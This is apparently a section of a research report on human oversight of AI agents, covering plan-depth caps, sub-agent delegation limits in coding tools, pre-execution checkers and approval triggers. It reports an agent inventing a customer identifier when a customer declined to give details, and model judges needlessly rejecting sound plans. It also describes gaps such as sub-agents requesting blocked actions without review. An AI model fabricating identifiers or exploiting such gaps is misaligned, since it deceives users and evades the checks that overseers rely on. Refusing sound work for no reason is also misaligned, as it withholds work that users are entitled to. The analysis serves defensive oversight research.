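A subgoal cap changes where errors can arise. Suppose a plan needs 64 leaf steps. At each goal or subgoal that divides into parts (a dividing node), the parts might not add up to the whole. Any two parts under the same node (a pair of siblings) might also conflict.

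| Shape | Depth | Dividing nodes | Pairs of siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 4 three times | 2 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 | 21 × 6 = 126 |
| Divides by 8 twice | 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 × 28 = 252 |
| Flat list of 64 | 0 | 1 | 2,016 |

If each division is wrong with probability q and each pair of siblings conflicts with probability c, the expected number of errors is 21q + 126c in the deepest plan, 9q + 252c in the middle one and q + 2,016c in the flat one. Capping the depth at one instead of two removes 12 divisions and adds 126 pairs, so it reduces expected errors only if q is more than 10.5 times c. Going from the middle plan to the flat one removes another eight divisions but adds 1,764 pairs, so it reduces expected errors only if q is more than about 220 times c. With q at 2% and c at 0.1%, the middle plan has the fewest expected errors, at 0.43, compared with 0.55 for the deepest plan and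 2.04 for the flat one.

These formulas make deep plans look better than they are, because they treat a conflict between two large subgoals as no more likely than one between two single steps. All three plans contain the same 2,016 pairs of steps. In the deepest plan, the six pairs of top-level subgoals cover 1,536 of them. If conflicts arise between individual steps, the deep plan has as many as the flat one. Its shape helps a reviewer only if each subgoal's description includes the details that matter to other branches. "Move the order history", for example, doesn't mention that the customers must already be in the new system.

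A cap can also hide complexity. Suppose the agent still divides by four but has to stop one level early. The plan now has 16 steps, five dividing nodes and 30 pairs of siblings, and it looks much easier to review. But the agent still has to deal with the other 16 divisions and 96 pairs while carrying out the larger steps, and a reviewer of the plan won't see them. If the customer-records plan says only "Convert the amounts to one currency", nothing prompts anyone to ask which day's exchange rate applies. For proofs, Lamport advised adding levels instead of removing them.

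### Limits on delegation in coding tools

Makers of coding tools have set limits on delegation, and some have changed them quickly. In the release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) announced on June 10 that sub-agents could start their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* that a new version turned nesting off by default six weeks later. It also allowed at most 20 sub-agents to run at once, so that a single message could not start an unlimited number. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the current default as three layers, which users can change.

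OpenAI took a different course with Codex. An earlier version of its *Subagents* set the default depth to one, so the main agent could start sub-agents but those could not start more. OpenAI warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which would use more tokens, time and computing resources and make the cost harder to predict. A later version lists no depth setting and limits only the number of agents open at once. The agent software OpenClaw limits both depth and width, with a default of five active sub-agents per agent, to prevent "runaway fan-out".

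These reasons are mostly about cost and runaway growth. They may justify a cap, but they are not evidence that a person checking the work will miss fewer errors with one.

A cap on delegation depth could still help a reviewer, because each layer of sub-agents adds a summary that can leave out details. In an interactive Claude Code session, nested sub-agents report to the agent that started them, and only the top-level sub-agent's summary reaches the user.

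Limiting depth doesn't reduce the amount of work, however. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent at the depth limit does its delegated work itself and returns one summary. The plan is therefore shallower, but that agent's transcript is longer because it contains steps that several agents might have shared, and the agent may have to compress more work into its summary. The depth limit doesn't control total width either, since Claude Code has no limit on how many sub-agents a session may start over time.

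A delegation cap may make no difference for many users. None of the sessions in He's collection had nested delegation, though some may date from before the tools allowed it.

### A small test of an added level

Afoud and Wu (2026) come closer to testing depth itself in *VReAct*. They gave a small language model five questions that each required a chain of four facts. The model could search and read a set of paragraphs. In some setups, the model treated each question as a single task. In others, a planner first divided it into subtasks, which added a level of subgoals.

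The researchers also tested automatic checks, simple programs that rejected, for example, an empty answer or a place name in reply to a "who" question. One setup added the model's own judgments.

| Setup | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, no planner | 10 | 0 |
| Planner only | 10 | 0 |
| Checks only | 10 | 8 |
| Checks and planner | 10 | 1 |
| Checks, planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

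With the checks in place, adding the planner cut the number of correct answers from eight to one. One cause was a shared budget of 12 steps, so four subtasks got three steps each, enough to search, read and answer but not to search again.

The other cause was a bad division of the question into subtasks, which checking each answer separately could not catch. In one case, the model had to identify the son of the navigator who had explored the east coast of a certain continent. The plan's second subtask returned a person's name, and its third was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in that result. The model answered "Lieutenant James Cook". Each answer passed its own check because it had the right form and appeared in a source. A program that compared the subtasks would have detected that the second returned a person where the third needed a region. Afoud and Wu's full design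 includes a check of this kind, but they had not built it.

The model judge rejected all five plans, often on the grounds that a plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so these rejections resemble the needless ones that Han and colleagues found when results were missing. The system then stopped planning and answered four of the five questions correctly.

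The pilot is too small to support a general rule. Afoud and Wu say that repeated runs gave identical results, so "eight of ten" means four questions out of five, although the single success with checks and a planner is inconsistent with identical repeats. The comparison between having checks and having none is even weaker evidence, because the versions with checks also blocked repeats of an identical action, which alone might have stopped the endless repetition that ruined the plain agent's runs.

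The result suggests that an extra level can do harm when nobody checks how its parts combine. However, the pilot measured the agent's success, and neither it nor the tool makers' documentation reports a reviewer's catch rate or false rejection rate under a depth cap.

### Checking actions before they run

A program can check an action just before it runs, whatever the plan's depth. Althoubi (*Look Before You Leap*, 2026) tested such a program on 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools. It checked whether each command had valid syntax, whether the tool existed and whether the tool accepted the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it ignored one ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the catch rate did not drop, which gave a Youden's J (catch rate minus false alarm rate) of 0.89.

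Even a 7% false alarm rate is high for a long plan, because a sound plan of 64 commands would draw four or five false alarms on average. The checks for syntax and missing tools raised no false alarms but caught only half of the invalid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests letting those two checks block a command while the check on options only gives a warning.

Althoubi also studied edits to program files. An instruction such as "replace lines 40–52" will overwrite the wrong lines, without causing an error, if someone has since added a line above them. When files had shifted by one line, edits of this kind corrupted 99.1% of them. A safer method searches for the surrounding code and makes no edit if the match is uncertain. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

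These checks test whether an action can run as written, but not whether it is a good idea. They could catch a misspelled export command in step 1 of the customer-records plan but would accept a valid command that merged the two Maria Lopezes. The errors in the study were also artificial. Althoubi tried only 51 commands and edits from a real model, and all were valid, so it can't show how many real mistakes the checks would stop.

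Checking the whole plan in advance can also catch steps that depend on each other in the wrong way. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had a model check that every tool in a plan existed, that its inputs had the right format, that its conditions held and that each value had a source. The planner revised the plan until it passed. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 on two sets of 200 tasks, BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, and ToolSandbox, which tests tools whose behavior depends on earlier actions.

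| Agent | BFCL: every call could run | BFCL: task succeeded | ToolSandbox: every call could run | ToolSandbox: task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |

Checking the plan doubled the share of runs without an invalid call but did not increase the number of tasks completed. Agents following an unchecked plan usually recovered from invalid calls, and on BFCL they succeeded in 88% of the runs that contained one. The check is therefore most valuable when a half-finished plan does damage that a later correction can't undo.

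The check also showed no clear benefit on 164 airline and retail tasks where a simulated customer kept supplying new information. One version raised the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0) and used about 40,700 more tokens and 177 more seconds per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans made in advance may go out of date during such conversations.

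*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that checked every action against company rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. The agent could revise any action the checker rejected. The study used an earlier version of the same airline and retail tasks and two fairly small models.

| Model and tasks | Succeeded: no checker | Succeeded: checker | Succeeded within the rules: no checker | Succeeded within the rules: checker |
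|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, but it made few of them compliant, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the checker stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions in retail. That figure probably leaves out most of the violations their audit found afterwards. Nearly all of this model's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A checker reading one action at a time could easily miss this, since an invented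 identifier looks like a real one. Compliance rates so close to zero may also mean the audit was too strict.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. It still concludes from the finding that safety rules should apply to whole plans. A narrower remedy might be enough for the most common violation. Sah and colleagues proposed a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, but they did not test it.

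### When should a person have to approve?

Automatic checks can't judge whether the user really wants two customers merged, so some decisions still need a person. The simplest rule is for the agent to ask about every action, but this leaves the reviewer less attention for each one. In the earlier search model, a reviewer who catches 90% of flaws when asked about eight actions would catch only 25% if the same total attention were spread over 64 actions. *Looks Fine to Me* also found tentative evidence that people become less alert after reviewing sound work.

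People call this problem approval fatigue, but a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If one request in 100 is unsafe, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99% of requests, and one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to plant unsafe requests and see whether people reject a smaller share of them as the number of requests grows.

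Delegation makes approvals harder to judge, because a request may come from a branch that the user isn't watching. Codex labels each request with the agent that made it and lets the user open that agent's thread before answering. In Claude Code, a permission granted to a sub-agent for the rest of the session also covers the main agent, so a user who thinks only about one harmless branch may approve more than they intended.

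Checkpoints at fixed intervals reduce the number of interruptions, but their timing doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do. With a stop after every eight steps, a 64-step plan needs eight reviews, including one at the end. An error at a random step will be followed by an average of 3.5 more steps before the next review. An irreversible step has a one-in-eight chance of coming right before a stop, and even then the reviewer sees it too late to prevent it.

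Review can instead be triggered by consequences, so that the agent stops before an irreversible step. This would also interrupt people much less often. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, stopping after every eight actions would mean seven interruptions in the median session, while commands that looked irreversible came up about once every five sessions.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge actions. Since June 19, 2026, it has blocked commands that discard a user's unsaved changes unless the user asked for that. It also blocks commands that dismantle cloud infrastructure unless the user named the specific part to remove. Auto mode became the default in August, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The classifier also checks each sub-agent before it starts. Anthropic added this check because a sub-agent could previously request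 a blocked action without review. The check addresses this risk of delegation without limiting how deep delegation can go.

A trigger works only if the software detects the dangerous action. Deleting a folder is easy to detect, but merging two customer records may look like a routine update, and a script can hide either action. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances. If the company keeps an untouched copy of its old records, it can reverse a bad merge, but it can't undo the harm if someone has already sent one customer another's invoice.

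The reviewer also needs the evidence behind the action. Suppose the agent stops before step 2 and asks, "Merge 214 duplicate customers?" The timing is right, but a person who sees only that question can't find the mistake. They need the matching rule and a list of the pairs, with differing dates of birth marked. The agent can produce that list only after step 1 has exported the records, so a review of the plan before it starts would come too early, no matter how few levels the plan had.
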